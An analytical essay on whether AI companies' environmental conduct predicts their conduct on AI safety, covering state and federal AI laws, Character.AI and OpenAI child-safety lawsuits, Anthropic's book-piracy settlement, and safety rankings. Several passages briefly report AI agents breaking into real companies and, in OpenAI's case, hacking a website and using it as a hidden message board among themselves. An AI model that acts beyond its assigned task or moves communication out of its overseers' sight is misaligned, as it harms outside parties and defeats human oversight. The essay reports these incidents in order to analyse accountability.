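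Incident reports under SB 53 stay out of public records, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, which resembles the EU's treatment of data centres. The law defines a critical incident narrowly, mostly requiring death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report the break-ins of 2026, but it disclosed them anyway.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature's June 2025 version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The technology industry lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, with no ban on release and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, and signed it in December. The law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting in January 2027. OpenAI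 and Anthropic welcomed the result while asking for a federal law.

Illinois took the opposite approach in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Such audits, which were dropped from SB 53, test whether a company does what its framework promises. None of the three laws lets a state stop a release, so each is weaker in that respect than a county's zoning power.

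Much more money has gone to the opponents of such laws than to their supporters. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favors one national framework instead of separate state rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who gave his own money rather than OpenAI's. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

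Anthropic (2026) announced that month that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency rules and against overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones. The two opposing sums total more than nine times as much, but they cover AI policy in general, and Public First Action has sought other donors, so the ratio for safety law is uncertain. Brockman later co-signed the proposal that labs should accept shared limits. The two positions are compatible if he wants national rules, but the proposal didn't name a law that would enforce the limits.

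Anthropic's donation is the clearest break from the environmental pattern, because a company that expects to be regulated is paying for a campaign to regulate it. Anthropic may gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet, and it already did most of what SB 53 requires. But it also backs independent testing and a government power to block dangerous models, which could stop its own releases. Its position has public support. In a YouGov survey of nearly 52,000 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), 71% wanted government involved in regulating AI, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three remedies, and only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology develops.

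### China, cures and speculative risks

The argument about rivals is also applied to countries. Altman and Brockman wrote that nations have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Opponents of state AI laws argue that regulation would help China overtake the United States. Anthropic cites the same race to argue for regulation. It lists American leadership alongside safeguards and calls for export controls on AI chips.

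The strength of the argument about a race between countries depends on how much a rule would slow a company down. Publishing a safety framework takes a few people some weeks and can't decide the race, but a six-month pause might. Companies rarely distinguish between light and heavy rules, and xAI didn't when it told a court that the military relied on Grok. The military's need for Grok was a reason to supply it with power, but turbines with pollution controls would have supplied that power too.

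Labs also point to future benefits, as they do when they claim that AI will cut emissions. Altman and Brockman mention scientific discovery and new treatments for disease. The argument is stronger for safety than for climate, where Google's forecast of a 5 to 10% cut rested on consultants' experience with clients. Delaying the release of a good medical model does delay its benefits. But most safeguards don't cause long delays, and auditing a model doesn't make it worse at searching for drugs.

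Other opponents call catastrophic risks speculative, which nobody can say about a data centre's water use. That doubt was reasonable in 2024, when nearly all the evidence came from thought experiments and artificial tests. The incidents of 2026 weakened it, because models broke into real companies and didn't always stop when the evidence suggested that the victims were real. The incidents were still far from a catastrophe, and in all four of Anthropic's cases a single model was pursuing an exercise that people had given it.

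The doubt is hard to reconcile with what the industry's leaders have written. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics suspected them of advertising how powerful their products were. Whatever their motive, no hyperscaler's chief executive has described the company's data centres as a risk on that scale.

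| Response | Environmental instance | Safety instance | Degree of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a rate without the total | Energy per prompt, without the number of prompts | Failure rates in tests, without the number of harmful uses | Close |
| Volunteering bad news | Microsoft gave up certificates that flattered its emissions | Anthropic's break-ins, Google's training error | Partial, and more common in safety |
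| Protecting competitive secrets | Google's water use in The Dalles | Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment | Partial, because METR saw the evidence |
| Promising without a checker | Ratepayer Protection Pledge | White House commitments, OpenAI's proposed limits | Close |
| Loosening an expensive promise | Google's narrower footprint, Meta's review of its 2030 date | OpenAI's clause on rivals, Anthropic's revised policy | Close, with a better excuse in safety |
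| Lobbying against strict rules | Secrecy clause in the EU's data-centre regulation | Opposition to SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act | Close for most companies |
| Paying to be regulated | None found | Anthropic's $20 million for Public First Action | None |
| Changing conduct | Google's air cooling in Chile, after a court ruling | OpenAI's pause in September 2026, after its own incident | Partial, because no court was involved |
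| Pointing to future benefits | AI will cut emissions by 5 to 10% | AI will speed up science and medicine | Close, with better evidence in safety |

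## Children's safety and copyright as two further cases

Carbon emissions and the risk of an AI catastrophe have no particular victims who could easily take a company to court. The parents of a child who died after months of talking to a chatbot can sue, and so can an author whose book a company copied. If companies concede so little on carbon because no one can easily sue them over it, we would expect them to concede more, and sooner, on children's safety and copyright.

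### Character.AI and its young users

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, many created by other users. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021 after leaving Google, and opened its website to the public in September 2022. In November 2023, Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old user, died by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in February 2024, according to The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026).

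Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. On the same day, Character.AI introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Two Texas families sued that December. The company soon promised parental controls and added a reminder for anyone who had been chatting for an hour, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. In September 2025 Peralta's parents and two other families sued, and the Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, how their chatbots affect children.

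On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company would lose about 10% of its 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens*). This change of conduct took effect 13 months after Garcia sued, and the company cited regulators' questions as a reason. OpenAI and Meta faced the same federal inquiry but kept open-ended chat for teenagers, so the difference probably came from the lawsuits, which were a much bigger threat to a company of about 70 people.

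It is unclear how well the restriction worked. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), filed in January, alleges that children can still reach open-ended chats by entering a false birth date. It cites a 60 Minutes broadcast in which researchers logged in with a fake age after the company had announced the restriction, but possibly before it took full effect.

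The attorney general also argues that the founders knew of the danger before they launched. Both had worked on Google's chatbot LaMDA, which Google declined to release. Shazeer said in 2023 that large companies had "concerns around launching products that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster. The complaint says the founders left Google after a dispute over LaMDA in June 2022, but they had started their company the year before, so that part of the argument fails. Still, they knew that a much larger company thought the risk too high.

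Evidence of the specific harm came later, in October 2023, when Peralta told a chatbot that she was planning to write a suicide note. 60 Minutes counted 55 mentions of her intention to die. The app never alerted her parents. The company therefore had a clear warning on its servers two years before it restricted teenagers' chats, though nobody there may have read it.

### What the bankruptcy left

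In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the terms are secret and the filings contain no admission of liability. The settlements presumably count as payment.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed the high cost of its business "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits contributed, but it is impossible to say how much. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) pointed out that the company was also competing with ChatGPT and Gemini.

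Bankruptcy normally freezes private lawsuits, and the claimants must share whatever remains with other creditors. At auction, one buyer offered over $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The two offers total about 2% of the $2.7 billion Google had agreed to pay in August 2024, less than three months before Garcia sued. Google was a party to the five settlements, so those families didn't have to rely on Character.AI's money alone.

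Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia tried to protect children in the sale of Character.ai by setting nine conditions. The standard sale contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The company has since said that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, when the judge could still add conditions.

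Disney had got what it wanted from Character.AI much faster than the families did. In 2025 it demanded that the company remove Disney characters, partly because it considered the chatbots dangerous to children, and by October 1 the company said it had done so. Deleting some characters costs far less than turning away every teenager, but Disney also had a copyright claim that the company was unlikely to defeat.

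### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. That day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and on September 29 it launched parental controls. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

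In September OpenAI also announced that it would predict users' ages, and it began doing so widely in January 2026. The system uses signals such as the stated age and the times of day when the person is active to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage settings, and adults can prove their age with a selfie.

OpenAI introduced parental controls five weeks after it was sued, but this was a smaller change than Character.AI's because the controls protect only teenagers whose families set them up. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sort users by age, since Altman wanted to relax the rules for adults, including on erotic conversations.

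The company had some warning before Raine died. In the August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the model Raine used, OpenAI noted that people might become emotionally reliant on it. His parents allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If that is right, OpenAI could already detect distress and could have built an alert for parents much earlier.

In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the rate implied about 1.2 million people a week. Readers could not calculate a similar total from Altman's energy figure. OpenAI measured the rate with its own classifiers, which may be unreliable for something so rare.

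OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for Raine's death. New suits have continued, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A suit can only be evidence that OpenAI's measures failed if the harm occurred after the company introduced them.

### The authors' case against Anthropic

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling, the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites in 2021 and 2022. Alsup quoted Amodei on wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring books lawfully. The company therefore knew it was bypassing lawful acquisition years before anyone complained.

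Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he found it had no right to build a library from pirated copies.

That part of the ruling exposed Anthropic to damages of $360 million to $72 billion. American law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work if the copying was wilful, and the case eventually covered roughly 482,000 books. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the payment comes to about $3,000 a book, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the books.

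The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). The payout for each book is only 2% of the maximum, but about four times the minimum. The total equals about five weeks of the rent Anthropic now pays SpaceX for computing, though it was a much heavier burden when Anthropic agreed to it in 2025 as a smaller company.

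The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to withdraw or retrain any model, and it gives the company no licence for the future. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic can keep training on books it buys. A second-hand copy may cost a few dollars, none of which goes to the author, so writers who object to the training itself gained little. Project Blue's developer in Tucson also made only a partial change.

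Anthropic began buying printed books in 2024, before Bartz sued. Alsup found that it had become wary, for legal reasons, of training on pirated books. Authors had sued OpenAI and Meta in the summer of 2023, so those lawsuits probably helped change Anthropic's conduct. But Anthropic kept the pirated library, and it paid the authors only after they sued it.

Other courts don't have to follow Alsup. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same federal district, also ruled for the AI company, Meta, on training, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence that Meta's model harmed the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. Anthropic's settlement didn't protect it from other claims, and in January 2026 music publishers sued it for more than $3 billion over songs they say it pirated.

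### Paying for permission

AI companies have also bought licences. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Associated Press in July 2023, before any major newspaper had sued it, and later signed others with Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp. The News Corp deal was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, then licensed its journalism to Amazon in 2025.

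Lawsuits are only part of the reason for these deals. A licence also gives a company fresh articles, clean archives and the right to display text in its answers, which fair use might not cover. Most of the money goes to large publishers, which can withhold material the companies want. Similarly, companies have promised to pay for power lines because they need the grid. They face no such pressure over emissions, because nobody can deny them use of the atmosphere.

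Individual authors have had fewer offers. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of them a three-year deal with an AI company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft. The deal paid $5,000 a title, split between author and publisher. That is more per book than Anthropic paid in its settlement for taking copies without permission. The two payments cover different rights, but the comparison suggests the settlement was not a harsh penalty by market standards.

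### How long companies took to change

| Case | First complaint or lawsuit | Response | Level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, minors | October 2024 | Ended open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Change of conduct | 13 months |
| OpenAI, minors | August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | Change of conduct, if parents opt in | 5 weeks |
| Anthropic, book buying | July 2023, against rivals | Started buying printed books, early 2024 | Change of conduct | Less than a year |
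| Anthropic, pirated books | August 2024 | Agreed to pay, September 2025 | Payment | 13 months |
| Google, Cerrillos | 2020 | Proposed air cooling, September 2024 | Change of conduct | About 4 years |
| Project Blue, Tucson | Mid-2025 | Proposed air cooling, autumn 2025 | Change of conduct | A few months |
| xAI, turbines | 2024 | Emissions tests and a cap on new turbines | Mostly disclosure | Over 2 years so far |

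Companies responded within 13 months in all four of the table's cases about children and books. The environmental cases range from a response within a few months to no clear change, and the fastest response came when a city could withhold something the developer needed. The table leaves out the hyperscalers' rising carbon emissions because no company has cut back what it builds in response to criticism.

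These results depend heavily on the starting date. Garcia's lawsuit put every chatbot company on notice, so OpenAI's delay was 11 months if counted from then. Character.AI took two years, counting from Peralta's death. Anthropic knew that its books came from pirate sites about three years before it began buying them in bulk.

How long each company took to respond also partly reflects how hard the change was. Parental controls are cheap for OpenAI, and printed books are cheap for Anthropic. Character.AI's ban was expensive, and the company adopted it only after a year of lawsuits and questions from regulators. Giving up gas turbines would delay a data centre by months or years.

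Seven cases are too few for a reliable average, and all of them became famous. Lawyers and reporters rarely publicise a complaint that a company ignored, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table shows. This bias may be stronger for children and copyright, where several cases became famous because of a large settlement or a company's retreat, whereas the Memphis turbines drew attention because xAI kept running them.

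## How far the environmental record predicts conduct on safety

Two explanations fit the cases so far. Companies may differ in character, so that one that behaves badly over gas turbines will also behave badly over dangerous models. Or they may mostly respond to the kind of pressure they face, which would explain why nearly all of them give way when a town can refuse them water and hardly any do over carbon. If character matters more than pressure, people can judge a lab's safety promises by its environmental record. Otherwise, they should ask who can stop the lab, and how.

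### Whether the same companies do well on both

The character explanation implies that the companies most open about the environment should also do well on safety. De Vries-Gao's ranking of environmental transparency covers the four hyperscalers, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded each company in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. The grades are averaged on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The indicators leave out environmental costs, so the two rankings measure different things.

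| Company | Environmental disclosure | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1st of 4 hyperscalers | 4th of 9 (1.32) | Middle group |
| Google | Level 2nd | 3rd (2.01) | Middle group |
| Microsoft | Level 2nd | Not graded | Not scored |
| Amazon | 4th | Not graded | Middle group |
| Mistral | Detailed study of one model | 9th (0.33) | Bottom group |
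| OpenAI | One per-query figure, no method | 2nd (2.28) | Middle group |
| Anthropic | No footprint | 1st (2.66) | Middle group |
| xAI | No footprint | 7th (0.65) | Bottom group |

Meta and Anthropic rank in opposite orders on environmental disclosure and safety. Meta is the most open hyperscaler on the environment but gets a D+ on safety, while Anthropic has published no footprint and gets the highest safety grade, though that is only a C+. Anthropic also leads in the index's separate grades for information sharing, with a B+ to Meta's D+, so the reversal doesn't come from comparing disclosure with conduct.

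Other companies don't fit the pattern. xAI does badly on both subjects, and Mistral came last on safety despite its detailed environmental study. Six companies have a safety grade and can be roughly ranked by environmental disclosure, with Meta first, then Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and Anthropic and xAI tied for last. Among the 14 pairs in which one company discloses more than the other, the more open company has the lower safety grade in nine and the higher grade in five. If there were no connection, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time. With so few companies, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least 13 of the 14 pairs showed the same relationship.

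The rankings can't show that a good environmental record predicts either a good or a bad safety record, but they do rule out a very strong link in either direction. They also partly reflect each company's type of business, since Meta owns its data centres and Anthropic mostly rents them.

A company's rank isn't stable even within one subject. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the safety index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Among the six companies that Wan and colleagues scored in all three years of their transparency index, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025, and AI21 Labs went from 25 points to 66. Some of this movement comes from how the companies were measured, since the transparency index changed its indicators and xAI, for the first time, didn't return the safety index's survey. But ranks and scores that change this much in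 a year or two are a poor guide to how a company will handle a different harm.

Character seems to explain some differences between companies under similar pressure. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute, while xAI sought defence work. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did, and more, and concluded that transparency mostly reflects how much a company cares about it.

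They also found that five of the largest companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, clustered in the middle of the ranking. They guess that big companies want to avoid a low score and gain little from a high one. Companies that changed their safety policies have often done so together, too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and between 2024 and 2026 all four reversed bans on military use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The company with the best grade and the company with a D+ both weakened their commitments, as one would expect if competition was pushing all of them.

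### Comparing the harms

The pressure explanation is about harms more than companies, so the test is whether harms with similar features get similar responses.

| | Local water and air | Carbon | Chatbot harm to children | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders measure it? | Yes, with meters and monitors | Yes, if they know the electricity use | Partly, from chat logs | Poorly, and the worst outcomes haven't happened |
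| Are the victims identifiable? | Neighbours | No | Families | Hacked companies are, but not the victims of a future disaster |
| Can anyone refuse permission? | Often | No | Rarely | The federal government, case by case |
| Is delay costly to the company? | Very | Nobody can impose it | Somewhat | Very |
| Can the harm be undone? | Partly | Hardly | Not if a child dies | Not after a catastrophe |
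| Does it also hurt the company? | Little | Almost not at all | Through lawsuits | Yes, perhaps fatally |

How well a harm is measured affects companies' conduct less than one might expect. Companies can calculate their carbon emissions from electricity bills, and several publish them every year, yet no company has cut back what it builds because of them. Character.AI turned teenagers away without a very precise measure of its chatbots' effect on them. Better measures of dangerous capabilities would help regulators write rules, but publishing them probably wouldn't change much by itself.

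Whether a harm can be undone doesn't seem to affect how companies respond either. In the successful cases, someone had a strong claim or an official could say no. Google changed its cooling in Chile after a court reopened its permit, Project Blue's developer changed its cooling too after Tucson withheld its water, and Anthropic paid authors who had a copyright claim.

Dangerous models resemble carbon emissions in the ways that matter most here. They could harm everyone, so no particular group has much reason to spend years fighting over one model. No town can refuse a model the way it can refuse a data centre. A lab that slows down alone also risks losing customers to rivals.

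But there are three large differences. The first is that a serious accident could destroy the lab that caused it, whereas no company is ever destroyed by its own carbon emissions. This gives a lab a reason to take some care, though less than the public would want.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said they were starting their companies partly to make advanced AI safe, whereas companies don't claim to build data centres to protect the climate. That founding purpose may be why both labs publish so much about risk, but both still loosened a safety promise once competition made it harder to keep.

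Staff care about safety as well. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, according to the office of George Whitesides, a California congressman. The office says the signatories include chief executives and chief scientists, so the statement is partly the companies' own position as well as pressure from staff. Employees who press harder may lose their jobs. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October, one of whom said it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That is one side's account, but it is a reason not to count on staff as the main check on a lab.

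### Permits for models

If pressure decides what companies do, the most useful thing to know about AI safety is whether it is subject to anything like a permit, a tariff or a reporting law. Three bills in Congress would create such measures, but none had become law by early December 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
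| Who tests the models | Licensed outside bodies | Licensed outside bodies | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Approval required first | Government can block a dangerous model |
| Other main feature | No binding federal safety standards | Licensing of advanced models | Liability, and limits on the pace of development |
| Closest environmental counterpart | Emissions report with an audit | Air permit | Permit and tariff |

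*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. In September, by contrast, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let Washington block unsafe models but would also have overridden the states' AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Keeping state powers could matter a good deal, since state and local bodies produced most of the changes in the environmental cases.

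The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, comes closest to a permit. It would give labs the same incentive that the threat of delay gives data-centre developers. If a new model would earn its lab $500 million a month, safeguards costing $100 million would break even if they cut the chance of a two-month delay by 10 percentage points.

A rough version of this power already exists. In June 2026, within days of Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend it under an export-control directive. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The Office of Rep. Lieu, which was promoting a bill to require a shutdown mechanism, said that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against two Anthropic models. Export law is meant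 to keep technology out of foreign hands, so it includes no standard for deciding whether a model is safe for Americans and no public hearing. By November Anthropic was selling a later version, Fable 5.2, so the order seems only to have delayed the product line, as local opposition does with most contested data centres.

A federal permit would also be weaker than a town's zoning vote in one respect, because the federal government is a customer for AI, while Tucson's council had no use for the data centre's output. The federal government intervened on xAI's side in Southaven. Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved xAI's power plant when the authorities wanted it built, and a licensing office could do the same for a model that the military wanted.

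### Liability as a tariff

A large-load tariff makes a developer pay for the power lines it requests, so that other customers don't have to. Liability similarly makes developers pay for accidents, and the SAFE AI Act would make them liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Liability would suit incidents like the 2026 break-ins, in which the victims were real companies that could calculate their losses and claim compensation.

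Liability would do much less to prevent a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a lab worth 1,000 had no reason to pay 10 to halve a 1% chance of doing 5,000 of damage. Even full liability wouldn't give it one, because the lab can't lose more than it is worth. Utilities faced the same problem with developers that might go bankrupt, and AEP Ohio dealt with it by making them prove in advance that they could pay. The equivalent for AI would be compulsory insurance. An insurer would have to charge about 50 to cover the risk without safeguards and 25 with them, so the lab would have a reason to pay 10 for the safeguards. But it is unclear whether any insurer could estimate that 1%, whereas a utility knows what a substation costs.

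The SAFE AI Act also goes beyond anything in the environmental cases. Hashim and colleagues point out that it would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISI) limit how quickly a company's models become more capable, and require human oversight of AI research. No environmental regulator limits how fast a company may add computing capacity. A handful of Ohio towns came closest when they voted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts.

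The bill's drawback is that most of its duties would start 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, those duties would begin in January 2029. Its sponsors had published only an outline and a discussion draft by early December. Bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before the session ends on January 3, 2027, so all three sponsors will probably have to start again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

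### Reports and audits

Reporting has advanced furthest. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws on safety frameworks and incident reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed. An incident report has one advantage over an emissions total: it describes a particular event, often with a victim.

The case for making such reports compulsory got stronger in September. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed a different break-in that July, so its openness about one incident did not guarantee openness about another. Even so, the labs have volunteered more about their models' failures than the hyperscalers usually do about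 emissions.

How much a reporting law reveals depends on its threshold. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The 2026 break-ins caused far less harm than that. A law that covered only risks of this size could miss the smaller failures that give warning of them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff draws a related lesson from social media, that companies don't regulate themselves when left to do so. Schiff favours independent monitors inside the labs.

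Auditors may arrive before any of these laws. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence leads, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the compulsory audits and data-sharing in one bipartisan bill could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The same objection came up in the fight over Google's water in The Dalles. Model developers do have secrets worth protecting, but an audit can protect them by publishing only the auditor's conclusions and not the evidence, which is roughly how METR's review of Anthropic worked.

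### Anthropic's own bill

In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* objected that the bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and that it would leave the Commerce Department as effectively the only agency able to stop a model. The objection to the threshold is weak, because the FRONTIER Act's July text used nearly the same numbers. The objection to limiting who can act is stronger, because so much of the environmental record depends on states and towns.

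Anthropic, the company with the highest safety grade, asked for milder terms when a law became likely. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had done the same in Ohio, where they backed a gentler version of the electricity tariff. Anthropic might reply that a modest bill can pass and a strict one can't. It has also funded a campaign in favour of regulation, which no hyperscaler has done on carbon. Its character still shows in what it asks for, but anyone who relied on that character to predict its lobbying would have expected it to seek a tougher bill.

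### Objections to the comparison

Hyperscalers and labs are different businesses, so Amazon's or Microsoft's conduct may be a poor guide to OpenAI's. This is a serious problem for the character explanation, because the two labs people most want to know about have almost no environmental record. It matters less for the pressure explanation, which concerns what outsiders can do to any company. The division between hyperscalers and labs is also getting weaker. Google and Meta are both hyperscalers and model developers, and Anthropic has bought gas engines. xAI owns its data centres and trains its own models. It ran turbines without permits and got a failing grade on safety, which makes it the best single case for the character explanation, but one company isn't enough to establish that explanation.

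Environmental law is also decades older than AI law. The Clean Air Act dates from 1970, while the first American state law on catastrophic AI risk took effect in 2026. Perhaps companies behave better over local pollution because regulators have had time to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because carbon has been a political issue for more than thirty years and companies still concede little on it. Ohio's data-centre tariff cut requests for power within months, but it came from a utility commission that already had staff, hearings and legal powers. A new AI regulator would have to build all of that, so it may take years to have a similar effect.

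The most damaging objection is that a writer can support any conclusion by picking cases. The pressure explanation was drawn from the Chilean, Tucson, Character.AI and copyright cases, so it should be expected to fit them. It doesn't fit some others. No outsider forced Microsoft to give up the certificates that made its emissions look lower, or made Anthropic replace a mild account of its break-ins with a harsher one. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 fits only if risk to the company itself counts as pressure, and if pressure is defined broadly enough to cover every case, it no longer explains anything. The fairest way to answer the objection is to say in advance what should happen next if the explanation is right.

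### Five predictions

The first three follow from the pressure explanation. The fourth applies it to carbon, and the fifth is a further check on character.

1. By March 31, 2027, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will each have confirmed that they have hired an outside safety auditor. The government asking for it has already shown that it can take a model off the market. The prediction fails if any of the three hasn't confirmed it by then. If those three comply and xAI alone doesn't, that would count in favour of character.

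2. By December 31, 2027, none of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI will have publicly endorsed a federal bill that makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions. Liability would cost them more than reporting does. A single endorsement of such a bill, with that clause still in it, would refute this.

3. By the same date, no leading lab will have stopped training its most capable models for a month or longer, except after an incident of its own, on a government order or under an agreement with rivals. The pause offers that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026 all depended on other companies stopping too. One lab that pauses alone because of outside criticism would be enough to refute the prediction, and it would be very good evidence that safety is unlike carbon.

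4. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will have published, by December 31, 2027, a location-based emissions total that includes the data centres it rents. The court ruling on California's law removed the main legal reason to do it. This is the least certain of the five, because Anthropic has hired a carbon-accounting firm and could simply decide to publish. A total from either lab refutes it.

5. At the end of 2027 Google will still rank above Meta in the latest AI Safety Index, and Meta will still be the only one of the four hyperscalers to report the water that power plants use on its behalf. The prediction fails if either half turns out wrong. If Meta overtakes Google on safety while keeping its lead on water, openness about one harm will look a little more like a sign of care about the other, though it will still be a comparison of two companies.
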